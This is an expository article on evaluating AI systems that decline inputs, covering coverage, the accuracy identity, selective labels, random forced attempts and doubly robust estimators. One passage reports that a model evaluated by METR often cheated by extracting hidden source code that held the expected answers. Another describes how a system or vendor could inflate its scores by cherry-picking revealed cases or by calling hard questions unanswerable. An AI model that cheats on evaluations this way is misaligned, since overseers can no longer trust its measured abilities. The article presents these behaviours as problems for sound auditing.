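# Random forced attempts as a check on the inputs an AI system declines

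## Why accuracy on attempted inputs can mislead

Some AI systems can decline an input. An image classifier may withhold a label when its confidence is low, a medical model may pass a scan to a radiologist, and a language model may reply that it does not know. Researchers call such systems abstaining classifiers, selective classifiers or classifiers with a reject option, and the literature on them goes back to the 1950s. Withholding doubtful answers makes the remaining ones more reliable, but it also makes the system harder to evaluate. A system that attempts only the inputs it is likely to get right will score well on them, but that score doesn't measure how it would perform on the rest. An auditor can check this with random forced attempts, which involve drawing some of the declined inputs at random, removing the option to decline, and scoring the system's answers.

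### The accuracy identity

A *declined input* is one that the system received but did not attempt because it abstained, deferred to a person or passed the input on. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system attempts. *Accuracy on attempted inputs*, also known as selective accuracy, is the share of attempts that are right. *Accuracy on declined inputs* is the share of declined inputs that the system would get right if it had to attempt them. *Overall accuracy without declining* is the accuracy the system would have on all inputs if it could decline none. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual score" for the general form of this last quantity, which works with any scoring rule, including rules that give partial credit.

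Every offered input is either attempted or declined, so the quantities fit together by simple arithmetic:

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on attempted inputs + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on declined inputs

An auditor who watches the system at work and knows the right answers can compute every term on the right-hand side except accuracy on declined inputs, where the system gave no answers to score.

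In a hypothetical audit, a system receives 10,000 inputs that all belong to one category as far as the auditor can tell. It attempts 6,000, gets 5,700 of those right (95%), and declines the other 4,000. Coverage is 60%, so the first term of the identity is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The second term is zero if the system would have got every declined input wrong, and 0.40 if it would have got every one right. The record is therefore consistent with any overall accuracy from 57% to 97%.

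| Accuracy on declined inputs | Right answers among the 4,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 57% |
| 30% | 1,200 | 69% |
| 60% | 2,400 | 81% |
| 95% | 3,800 | 95% |
| 100% | 4,000 | 97% |

The lower limit on overall accuracy is coverage times accuracy on attempted inputs, and the upper limit is that figure plus the share declined. The gap between the limits therefore equals the share declined, here 40 percentage points, and more data with the same coverage would not narrow it. Overall accuracy can be at most 2 points above the reported 95%, but it can be as much as 38 points below.

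### How large the gap can be

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a model that sorts photographs containing animals from empty ones and defers some of them to a human reviewer. The model's accuracy was 97.8% on the images it kept and 57.7% on the images it deferred. It deferred only about 1% of images, so its accuracy on all of them was about 97.4%. If it had deferred 40% with the same two accuracies, the overall figure would have been about 82%. Lower accuracy on declined inputs reduces overall accuracy in proportion to the share of inputs declined.

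Choe and colleagues built a simulated comparison in which the usual metrics show little of the difference between two classifiers. Each classifier abstained near its own decision boundary, the line where its prediction switches from one class to the other. Classifier A attempted 55% of the inputs and got 86% of those right; classifier B attempted 62% and got 81% right. A buyer might reasonably hesitate between them. If neither could abstain, A would have got 86% of all inputs right and B 74%. It follows from the identity that B's accuracy on the inputs it declined was about 63%, while A was about as accurate on the inputs it declined as on those it attempted.

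Systems with the same underlying ability can also get different scores on the inputs they attempt. Choe and colleagues show this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They gave one image classifier two abstention rules. One version abstained whenever its top probability fell below 0.8, the other only below 0.5. The stricter version had a selective score 0.06 higher and coverage 20 points lower. (The score was the Brier score, which rewards probabilities close to the truth.) Both versions used the same classifier, so the difference in score came only from the threshold.

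When a competent person handles everything the system declines, accuracy on attempted inputs, taken together with coverage, may be close to what the user wants to know. In 2017, Condessa and colleagues proposed a metric that even rewards a system for being wrong on the inputs it declines, reasoning that it had no need to abstain if it would have been right. Choe and colleagues accept that this suits the training of an abstention rule, but object that it does not suit cases where somebody may later use the withheld predictions. One of their examples is a customer who tests the free version of an image-labelling service, which abstains, before paying for a version that does not. Another is a safety-critical system whose withheld predictions serve as a backup when something else fails. In such cases the customer or operator needs overall accuracy, and accuracy on attempted inputs is a poor substitute.

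### Hidden features and the failure of case-mix adjustment

Auditors often respond to selection by adjusting for case mix. They compute accuracy separately in each visible category, then weight the categories by how many inputs the system received in each, instead of how many it attempted. Suppose the system in the example also receives 10,000 inputs in a second category, attempts 1,000 of them and gets 700 right. Pooling the two categories gives 6,400 right answers in 7,000 attempts, or 91%. Weighting them equally gives 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%. The adjustment removes the advantage the system gained by declining most inputs in the second category.

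Within each category, however, the adjustment assigns the declined inputs the same accuracy as the attempted ones. In the first category, it applies 95% accuracy to the 4,000 declined inputs and so counts 3,800 right answers that the system never gave. This is justified only if, within the category, whether the system declines an input is unrelated to its chance of answering correctly. A system designed to decline when its estimated chance of success is low does not meet this condition.

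The system may decline inputs based on a *hidden feature*, a property of an input that the system can use and the auditor cannot observe. Suppose the inputs are scanned forms, and the auditor's records include the type of form but not how legible the scan was. The system attempts the 6,000 legible scans, reading 95% of them correctly, and declines the 4,000 smudged ones. If it would read 30% of the smudged scans correctly, its overall accuracy is 69%. If it would read 90% correctly, the figure is 93%. The auditor's table is the same in both cases, so the adjusted estimate is 95% either way.

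Statisticians call the condition that fails here *missing at random*. It means that among inputs that look alike to the analyst, whether the system declined gives no further information about whether it would have been right. Choe and colleagues prove that this condition always holds if the test data are independent of the training data and the analyst takes the whole input into account. The system has access only to the input, not the correct answer, so its decision to decline adds no information beyond the input itself. An auditor who has the form type but not the scan has only part of the input, so the guarantee does not apply.

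Suppose the auditor then obtains the scans and measures legibility. The category splits into legible forms, all attempted, and smudged forms, all declined. The auditor now has no attempted smudged forms from which to estimate accuracy on the declined ones. Such an estimate requires every input to have some chance of being attempted, a condition Choe and colleagues call *positivity*. A fixed rule, such as declining whenever confidence is below a threshold, violates positivity, and the classifier could then be arbitrarily bad on the inputs it declines without the data showing it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the related argument that, with human decisions, standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when the analyst can observe every relevant feature.

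Extrapolation can still work in favourable conditions. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, the abstention rule was a fixed threshold, so positivity was in doubt. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions ran from −0.005 to 0.018, which included the true value of zero. The analysts had a detailed numerical description of every image, taken from the same pre-trained network that the classifiers used, and an outside auditor will often have much less. An error common to both versions would also cancel in the difference, so the result is weaker support for an estimate of one system's accuracy. Choe and colleagues suggest that for safety-critical uses a policy may have to enforce positivity. One way to do so is to make the system attempt a random sample of the inputs it declines.

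### The selective labels problem

The same difficulty has a longer history in the study of human decisions, where it is called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it with the example of bail. A judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. A risk-assessment tool is meant to inform that decision by predicting whether the defendant would miss the court date or commit a new crime (Liu, Raji et al., 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Testing such a tool requires outcomes to compare with its predictions, but a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge has released him. Jailed defendants have no such outcome, and they differ from released defendants in the very ways that led the judge to detain them, some of which are not recorded.

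Release corresponds to an attempted input and detention to a declined one, but the judge who selects the cases is separate from the tool under test. An AI system that declines inputs selects its own test cases, so the system or its developer may benefit from the selection. The statistical problem is the same in both settings, and researchers are still working on it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as one of using data from the decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

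Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out how much an analyst can learn from such data. They study a frontier, meaning the set of best attainable combinations of an algorithm's error rates for two groups of people and its fairness between the groups. They first allow the selection to depend on anything, including facts that a judge knew but the records omit. The share of positive outcomes among the unobserved cases can then be anything from 0 to 1, for each group and each combination of recorded attributes. The same reasoning gave the 57% and 97% above. The analyst can therefore only put bounds on the frontier, and even on the error rate of a single fixed algorithm. The analyst can still determine fairness if it means that the two groups receive a given decision equally often, because that calculation doesn't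 use outcomes.

The analyst can sometimes show that an algorithm is worse than an alternative without knowing how accurate either one is. Liu, Molinari and Velez fill in every missing outcome as though the algorithm in use had been right about it. This is the assumption most favourable to that algorithm, and it corresponds to the 97% in the example. If the alternative still makes fewer errors for both groups, and is no less fair, then it makes fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are. The theorem covers only outcomes with two possible values. It also requires some observed outcomes of each value at every combination of recorded attributes, so it does not apply to a kind of case that the decision-maker always declines.

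An auditor can obtain a single frontier instead of a range by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Selection on a hidden feature violates the first assumption. The auditor could still make it and report a precise figure, but the precision would come from the assumption. Other methods use differences between lenient and strict decision-makers, but they need several decision-makers who face comparable cases.

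### Reasons for declining

The argument so far has assumed that a system declines because it might be wrong. Choe and colleagues define abstention this way, as a response to inputs on which the classifier is unsure. Deployed systems, especially language models, also decline for other reasons, and a count of declined inputs does not distinguish between them.

A system may decline an input because it is unlikely to find the correct answer, because no correct answer exists, or because carrying out the request may do harm. A question has no correct answer when, for example, it rests on a false premise or asks for a fact that nobody recorded. If difficulty means one minus the probability that a named solver succeeds under stated conditions, only a refusal for lack of ability implies that the input is difficult. For a question with no correct answer, the probability of success is undefined, and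 a harmful request, such as one for instructions for making a weapon, may be easy for the system to fulfill.

If 1,000 of the 4,000 declined inputs in the example had no correct answer, scoring forced answers to them as wrong would lower overall accuracy for a reason unrelated to ability. They should be left out, which leaves 9,000 inputs and changes the limits to 5,700/9,000 and 8,700/9,000, or about 63% and 97%. An auditor should identify such inputs by examining them and should not rely on the reason the system gives. Otherwise, a system could improve its record by describing hard questions as unanswerable or dangerous. Harmful requests should be excluded for a different reason, which is that forcing an attempt at one may itself cause the harm. In the running example, all 4,000 declined inputs have correct answers and are harmless to attempt.

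Real deferral rules can be hard to fit into any such classification. The animal-photograph model mostly deferred empty images, because the human reviewers tended to make their mistakes on images that did contain animals. Its rule depended on the reviewers' strengths as well as the model's weaknesses. When a rule works this way, deferral is weak evidence that an image was hard for the model.

### Late handovers and discarded runs

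A similar problem arises when a driver-assistance system stops partway through a task. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas running Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. A driver must supervise Autopilot throughout. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, on average. A driver can do very little in that time. If a safety statistic counted only crashes in which Autopilot was in control at the moment of impact, it would leave out crashes like these and make the system look safer than it was.

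According to some later accounts, the timing did inflate Autopilot's safety figures. NHTSA doesn't claim this in the document, and the published counting rules are evidence against it. Tesla's 2020 Impact Report says the company counts any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within the previous five seconds. Federal reporting rules use a 30-second window, according to MalaysiaNow's *Tesla driver-assistance involved in 273 US crashes, says report*. A crash one second after a handover falls within both windows. Koopman is among the critics of Tesla's figures, but in *New Tesla FSD safety data* he objects to other problems in the company's newer data for its Full Self-Driving system, such as an overstated figure for the vehicles used as a comparison.

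The choice of window can matter a lot. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) covers 145 crashes of automated vehicles in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 26 of them (18%), the automated system was disengaged right before the crash, so a count limited to vehicles still in automated mode would have included only 119. The crash reports also leave out cases where a safety driver took over and prevented a collision, so they can't show how often a handover was necessary.

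In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and about 71 hours when it discarded them.

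Unlike declined inputs, these excluded runs were tasks the model attempted, and METR decided how to treat the attempts. Both situations leave a result unknown, here whether the model could have finished the task honestly. Counting all the cheating runs as failures and then all of them as successes produces the same kind of range as 57% to 97%. Discarding them means scoring the model only on the remaining runs, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

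## How a random forced attempt measures the declined inputs

The most direct way to learn a system's accuracy on declined inputs is to make it attempt some of them. The auditor can force attempts on a sample of inputs the system has already declined, remove the option to decline from a random share of inputs in advance, or give the system every input twice, once with the option and once without. These designs are meant to estimate the same quantities but need different records.

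### Drawing from the declined inputs

The system first handles the inputs as usual, and the auditor records whether it attempted or declined each one. The auditor then takes a random sample of the declined inputs, and the system must answer every input in the sample. Each of these answers is a *forced attempt*, and the auditor scores it like any other answer.

In the running example, the system received 10,000 inputs, attempted 6,000, got 95% of those right and declined 4,000. Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the 4,000 and the system gets 160 right. The estimate of accuracy on declined inputs is simply the share right in the draw, 160/200 = 80%. The accuracy identity then gives

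overall accuracy = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.57 + 0.32 = 0.89

Before the draw, the record was consistent with any overall accuracy from 57% to 97%. Forcing the system to attempt a random 2% of the inputs replaces that range with an estimate of 89%, whose sampling error depends on the size of the draw.

The estimate works because every declined input had the same chance of being selected, 200 in 4,000 or 5%. On average, the proportion of inputs the system would get right is therefore the same in the sample as among all the declined inputs. The auditor doesn't need to know why the system declined them or what they have in common.

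The system must decline inputs before it can tell which ones the auditor will draw. Otherwise it could attempt the hard inputs the auditor was going to draw and decline others in their place. The log must also be complete, because the auditor cannot draw a declined input that the vendor has deleted, and the estimate does not cover it.

### Unequal draw probabilities

An auditor may want to select some declined inputs more often than others, for instance where an error would be serious. Inputs then differ in their *draw probability*, the chance that the auditor selects them for a forced attempt. A plain average of the results can mislead in this case, so the auditor weights each result by one over its draw probability.

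Suppose the inputs are scanned forms, and 1,000 of the declined forms came from hospitals and 3,000 from other senders. The auditor draws 100 from each group, so the draw probabilities are 1/10 and 1/30. The system gets 50 of the hospital forms right and 90 of the others. The plain average is 140/200, or 70%, which is too low because hospital forms make up half of the draw but only a quarter of the declined forms. Weighting each form by the inverse of its draw probability counts each hospital form as 10 forms and each of the others as 30. This gives 50 × 10 + 90 × 30 = 3,200 right answers among 4,000, or 80%.

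Answers to attempted inputs are already on record, so they each have a weight of one. The general estimator is therefore

overall accuracy = (right answers on attempted inputs + sum over the draw of score ÷ draw probability) ÷ all inputs

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the equal draw of 200, this is (5,700 + 160 × 20)/10,000, or 89% again.

If the auditor decides separately for each declined input, with a 5% chance each time, the size of the draw varies around 200. Suppose 210 inputs are drawn and the system gets 168 of them right, which is 80%. The weighted total is 168 × 20 = 3,360. Dividing it by 4,000, the number of declined inputs, gives 84%, which is too high because the draw was larger than expected. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 210 × 20 = 4,200, gives 80%. This second estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the draw grows, but it usually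 varies less from draw to draw.

### Removing the option in advance

The auditor can also choose a random share of all the inputs before the system sees any of them, and remove the option to decline on those. The system handles the rest as usual. The forced group is then a random sample of everything the system was due to receive, so its accuracy is a direct estimate of overall accuracy without declining. To get accuracy on declined inputs, the auditor rearranges the identity:

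accuracy on declined inputs = (overall accuracy − coverage × accuracy on attempted inputs) ÷ (1 − coverage)

Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of 10,000 inputs at random and forces the system to attempt them, and it gets 890 right. Of the other 9,000, it attempts 5,400 and gets 5,130 right, so coverage is 60% and accuracy on attempted inputs is 95%. The estimated accuracy on the declined inputs is therefore (0.89 − 0.57)/0.40 = 80%.

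In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) publish a short program that does this subtraction for language models that refuse factual questions. It uses error rates instead of accuracies and limits the answer to between 0 and 1, since sampling error can push the result outside that range. The first number entered must be right answers as a share of all questions, because the code divides it by coverage, although the accompanying text describes it as accuracy on attempted questions. In the example, entering 0.57 gives an accuracy of 80% on the refused questions, whereas entering 0.95 gives 72.5%.

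With this design, the auditor can estimate overall accuracy without a log of what the system declined. That helps when a system passes inputs to another system or a person without recording it. But many of the forced attempts, here about 600 of the 1,000, go to inputs the system would have attempted anyway. The subtraction also magnifies errors. A one-point error in overall accuracy becomes a 2.5-point error in accuracy on declined inputs when coverage is 60%, and a 20-point error when coverage is 95%.

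The subtraction also assumes that removing the option to decline doesn't change the system's accuracy on inputs it would have attempted by choice. Suppose the change in instructions lowered that accuracy from 95% to 93%. Overall accuracy would fall to 87.8%, and the formula would put accuracy on declined inputs at 77%, even though accuracy on those inputs hadn't changed.

### Giving every input twice

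A person who has seen a question once may remember it. Software can often take the same input twice with no memory of the first time, provided the auditor starts a new session and clears anything that the first run stored. The auditor can then run every input with the option to decline and again without it, and match the results. In the running example, the two runs might produce these counts:

| With the option to decline | Right when forced | Wrong when forced | Total |
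|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Declined | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| All inputs | 8,900 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

Overall accuracy is 8,900/10,000 and accuracy on declined inputs is 3,200/4,000, without any weighting or rearranging. The top row also shows whether the system does as well when forced to attempt the inputs as it did when it attempted them by choice.

Pan and colleagues use a less demanding version of this design on 16 language models. In the first pass, a model could answer each question or mark it as unanswered. In the second, the researchers gave it only the questions it had left unanswered and instructed it to always answer. They kept the first-pass answers for the rest. The second pass therefore included every declined input, which is equivalent to a draw probability of one.

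They use the four resulting counts to calculate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. The counts in the table above correspond to an index of about 0.45. Unlike accuracy on declined inputs, the index requires an assumption about the joint distribution of the two probabilities, because a single refusal doesn't show how likely the model was to refuse. The researchers assume a shape based on the normal curve.

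Language models often choose their words partly at random, as the models in this test did, and may refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next. This can bias an estimate that combines answers from two runs. Suppose a model recalls a certain fact on six runs out of ten and answers correctly, and declines on the other four. If it always guesses wrong when recall fails, its accuracy without the option to decline is 60%. An auditor who starts a fresh run after each refusal sees 60% of the forced attempts succeed and calculates 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%, which is the model's accuracy when it gets a second try after each refusal.

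The auditor can avoid this error by making the model continue the run in which it declined, or by measuring overall accuracy in a complete second run without the option to decline. That second run would also reveal the error, because forced accuracy on the inputs the model had attempted by choice would be 60% instead of 100%.

When a person handles the inputs that a system defers, comparing the person's answers with the system's also shows how deferral changed accuracy. If a reviewer gets 92% of the declined forms right and the system would have got 80%, deferring them gains 12 points on those forms. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that an analyst with both sets of answers can identify this effect for individual inputs as well as on average. When only the person's answers are available, the paper uses a regression discontinuity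 design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. This gives the effect only near the point where the system begins to defer, and the system may do much worse on inputs far from it.

### Abstentions as missing data

Choe and colleagues try to recover the same information without forcing any attempts, but their method depends on two conditions that a forced attempt can supply.

An evaluator can treat each withheld prediction as a missing value, like a blank answer in a survey. The classifier has a prediction for every input X, even when it abstains, and that prediction would earn some score S. The evaluator sees S only when the classifier reveals its prediction. The counterfactual score is the average of S over all inputs, written E[S].

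The measurement relies on the two conditions introduced earlier, missing at random and positivity. Positivity requires every input to have at least some minimum chance, ε, of being attempted. A classifier can satisfy it by calculating a probability of abstaining for each input and then abstaining at random with that probability. When both conditions hold, the attempted inputs of each kind are a fair sample of all inputs of that kind. The evaluator can therefore estimate the expected score for each kind from the attempts, then average over all the inputs the system received.

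Doing this in practice requires estimates of two unknown functions. One is m(X), the expected score on an attempted input, and the other is q(X), the probability that the system attempts it. A *plug-in* estimate uses only the former and averages m(X) over all inputs. A *weighting* estimate uses only the latter and divides each observed score by q(X), just as an auditor divides by the draw probability. The *doubly robust* estimator combines them:

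estimate of E[S] = average over all inputs of [ m(X) + A × (S − m(X)) ÷ q(X) ]

The calculation starts from a predicted score for every input. For each input the system attempted, the calculation then takes the difference between the predicted and actual scores and divides it by the chance of an attempt. The kinds of input that the system usually declines therefore count for more on the few occasions when it attempts them. If the predictions for these inputs are too high, the correction lowers the estimate.

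The method is called doubly robust because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the two functions, so the bias is zero if either function is exactly right. Choe and colleagues show that the bias is at most this product divided by ε. If each function has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and every input has at least a 20% chance of an attempt, the bias is at most 0.1 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.05. To keep the estimates from fitting noise, the evaluator learns the functions on one part of the data and applies them to another, then swaps the parts.

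### How well the estimator performed

Choe and colleagues tested the three estimators on their simulated comparison of classifiers A and B, where they knew that the true difference between the counterfactual scores was about 0.12. Each run had 2,000 points scattered over a square, with a diagonal line separating two classes and 15% of the labels flipped at random. The classifiers abstained with a probability of 80% near their decision boundaries and 20% elsewhere, so both conditions held. The researchers used each estimator to compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference. A valid interval should miss the true difference in about 5% of the 1,000 runs.

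| Model used to learn the two functions | Plug-in: misses (width) | Weighting: misses (width) | Doubly robust: misses (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Super learner | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

The super learner combines several flexible models. When it was used, weighting and the doubly robust estimator both gave valid intervals, but the doubly robust intervals were half as wide, 0.06 against 0.12. Halving an interval's width by collecting more data usually takes about four times as much data. The plug-in intervals were very narrow and nearly always missed the true value.

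The top row shows that the name "doubly robust" can mislead. Neither of the true functions was linear, so linear models got both wrong, and the doubly robust interval missed the truth in every run. When the researchers varied the minimum chance of an attempt between 50% and 10%, the flexible models' intervals were valid down to about 20% but missed the truth too often below that.

In tests on photographs from CIFAR-100, the researchers compared two versions of one classifier that abstained at random to different degrees. The interval for the difference in score ran from −0.014 to 0.008, which includes the true value of zero. For two classifiers whose scores differed by about −0.029, the interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028, which excludes zero but only just includes the true difference. The method had also succeeded with fixed thresholds, where positivity fails, but the researchers attributed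 that to coincidence, because the two versions happened to abstain on similar photographs and to have similar scores on them, 0.604 and 0.576.

### When the auditor sees less than the system

The proof that scores are missing at random applies only when the evaluator sees the whole input. The scanned forms show how a hidden feature affects all three estimators, even when positivity holds. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 forms are legible and 4,000 are smudged. The system declines partly at random, attempting 90% of the legible forms and 15% of the smudged ones.

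| | Forms | Accuracy | Attempted | Right | Declined | Right if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 6,000 | 97% | 5,400 | 5,238 | 600 | 582 |
| Smudged | 4,000 | 77% | 600 | 462 | 3,400 | 2,618 |
| All | 10,000 | 89% | 6,000 | 5,700 | 4,000 | 3,200 |

Even a smudged form has a 15% chance of being attempted, so an auditor who can see legibility can estimate accuracy correctly by any of the three methods. For example, the plug-in estimate is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 89%, and weighting gives 5,238/0.90 + 462/0.15 = 8,900 right answers out of 10,000.

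To an auditor who can't see legibility, all 10,000 forms look alike, so each has an estimated 60% chance of an attempt and an expected score of 95%. The plug-in estimate is therefore 95%. Weighting gives 5,700/0.60 = 9,500 right answers, or 95%. The doubly robust estimator also gives 95%, because the differences between actual and predicted scores cancel out. All three estimates are six points too high, and their agreement could give the auditor false confidence. Better models of attempts and scores would not help, because both are already exactly right for the forms as the auditor sees them.

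This can happen by accident, because a deployed language model may receive a user's earlier messages or web search results that are missing from the auditor's log. Random variation in a model's output can also break the condition, even when the log is complete. Choe and colleagues assume that a classifier always makes the same prediction for the same input, but the model that recalls a fact on six runs out of ten does not. Its failure to recall the fact causes both the refusal and the wrong answer, so the decision to decline is related to the score even though the input stays the same.

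### Why the auditor's own draw works

An auditor can use a random draw to estimate the system's accuracy on the declined forms without knowing that legibility matters. Of the 4,000 declined forms, 600 are legible and 3,400 are smudged, so a draw of 200 will contain about 30 legible and 170 smudged forms. The system would get about 29 of the legible forms and 131 of the smudged ones right, for a total of 160, or 80%. The same reasoning applies to every other hidden feature.

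By forcing attempts at random, the auditor replaces an unknown reason for missing scores with a known one. Once the system has declined an input, only the auditor's random number determines whether the auditor sees a score, and that number is unrelated to the input, the correct answer and anything inside the system. Scores among the declined inputs are therefore missing at random without adjustment for any covariates. Positivity holds as long as every declined input has some chance of selection.

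Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, work out this idea for a different problem. Social scientists often have a language model label thousands of documents cheaply and have experts label a small sample. The method in the paper uses the doubly robust formula, with the experts' labels as the observed values and the language model's labels as a basis for predictions. It replaces the estimated chance of observation with the sampling probability that the researchers set. Because that probability has no error, one factor in the product of errors is zero, so the bias is zero however bad the predictions are. Egami and colleagues attribute this guarantee mainly to the research design. The guarantee holds only if the researcher knows every document's sampling probability and each one is above zero.

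One test used 500 documents that a language model had sorted into misinformation and other text with 77.6% accuracy. Estimates of the proportion of misinformation based only on the model's labels were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true proportion in only 0.6% of trials. With 100 expert labels and the doubly robust correction, the bias was close to zero and the intervals contained the true proportion in 96.2% of trials. The 100 expert labels alone also gave valid intervals (94.8%), but their typical error was 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the combined method. The randomly sampled expert labels thus accounted for most of the improvement, and the model's predictions added some precision.

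*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human labels that contain errors. The same two requirements apply, and the calculation must also include any further variables that the draw probability depends on. In the paper's simulations, estimates from uncorrected labels were off by 0.06 to 0.14, and their confidence intervals, about 0.005 wide, never contained the true value.

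An auditor can use predictions about the declined inputs in the same way. Suppose the auditor first assumes, from the case mix, that the system would get 95% of the 4,000 declined forms right, or 3,800. That implies 190 right answers in a draw of 200, but the system gets 160, which is 30 fewer. Each form in the draw stands for 20, so the auditor subtracts 30 × 20 = 600 from 3,800 and gets 3,200, or 80%, the same estimate the draw gives without the poor prediction. A prediction that distinguished hard forms from easy ones, perhaps based on how a second model handled each form, would make the estimate more precise. According to *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019), which applies the technique to paid human labelling, weighting alone has a large variance when the sampling probability is small. Predictions can reduce that variance even if they are imperfect.

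The 5% draw probability in the example reduces precision but introduces no bias, because the auditor who makes the draw knows the probability exactly. It is not comparable to the 20% at which the simulated intervals began to fail. In the simulation, the evaluator had to estimate the chance of an attempt from the data, and mistakes in a small probability have a large effect on the weights.

### Revealing an agreed fraction

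Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its withheld prediction on at least a fraction ε of abstentions. They note that vendors have reason to abstain to limit their liability for wrong predictions, as well as out of caution, and that a vendor could defeat their estimator by making abstention nearly certain on some inputs. Under the proposal, the parties would agree on ε, and the evaluator would get the data that positivity requires without the vendor having to disclose its whole classifier.

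A vendor could instead hand over the underlying classifier's predictions without any record of abstentions. This would reveal the counterfactual score, but Choe and colleagues consider it insufficient because they think evaluators and users also need to know how the system performs on the inputs it tends to decline. Two systems with an overall accuracy of 89% could perform very differently on those inputs.

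The proposal doesn't make clear who chooses which predictions to reveal. One passage requires a chance of at least ε that the classifier will not abstain, which suggests a random draw. Another requires predictions for a fraction of abstentions, and a vendor could meet that by picking favourable cases. With ε at 5%, the vendor of the form reader could reveal its predictions for 200 of the 600 legible forms it had declined. About 97% would be right, and the evaluator would calculate an overall accuracy of 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.97, or nearly 96%, when the true figure is 89%. The vendor can't do this if the auditor makes the random draw after the system's decisions to decline are final.

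### Compliance, effort and working conditions

Random selection makes the inputs in the draw representative of the declined inputs. The forced answers reflect the system's ability only if it answers every input in the draw, puts in as much effort as it would on an input it had chosen, and has the same tools and time. If it still refuses, the auditor needs a rule for scoring the refusal. Pan and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer.

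If a model makes forced attempts under different conditions from its normal work, the effect of those conditions can look like a difference in ability. Suppose a language model can normally search the web but the auditor's test setup has no search tool. If the model's accuracy on the declined inputs drops from 80% to 70% as a result, the estimate of overall accuracy drops from 89% to 85%. Extra time for forced attempts could make the estimate too high. The wording of the instruction may also matter, since a model told that it must answer might guess quickly instead of working through the problem.

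In the test by Pan and colleagues, the two passes differed in their sample responses as well as their instructions. Each prompt included ten sample questions. In the first-pass prompt that most encouraged refusal, six of these had "unanswered" as the response, while in the second pass all ten had answers. The researchers therefore checked whether the prompts affected accuracy, using questions that a model had answered under both prompts in a pair. When they compared first-pass prompts with each other, the two answers were both right or both wrong for over 90% of such questions. They also describe agreement with the second-pass prompt as high.

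An auditor can run a similar check by mixing some inputs the system attempts by choice into the forced set. If the system gets 95% of them right by choice and only 85% when forced, something about the forced condition is lowering its performance. Matching scores are weaker evidence that forcing has no effect, because the system could perform normally on these inputs and still make less effort on the ones it had declined.

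## How many forced attempts are needed

An auditor may need only a few dozen forced attempts to show that a system does worse on the inputs it declines, but may need several hundred to measure how much worse. The number depends mainly on the precision the auditor wants, and much less on how many inputs the system declined.

### Estimating accuracy on declined inputs

The *standard error* of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the true value. For a random draw of n declined inputs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is accuracy on declined inputs. In the running example, the auditor draws 200 of the 4,000 declined inputs and the system gets 80% right, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is 5.5 points and the 95% confidence interval is 74.5%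 to 85.5%.

An auditor who wants a margin of w can solve for the size of the draw:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ w²

For a margin of 5 points, n is 246 if p is 0.8 and 385 if p is 0.5. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, 385 attempts are enough whatever the true accuracy is.

The estimate of overall accuracy is more precise than the estimate for declined inputs, because the accuracy identity multiplies the standard error by the share of inputs declined. Here the result is 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.1 points, so overall accuracy is 89% with a margin of 2.2 points. An auditor who needed overall accuracy only to within 5 points could accept a margin of 12.5 points on the declined inputs, which takes 40 forced attempts.

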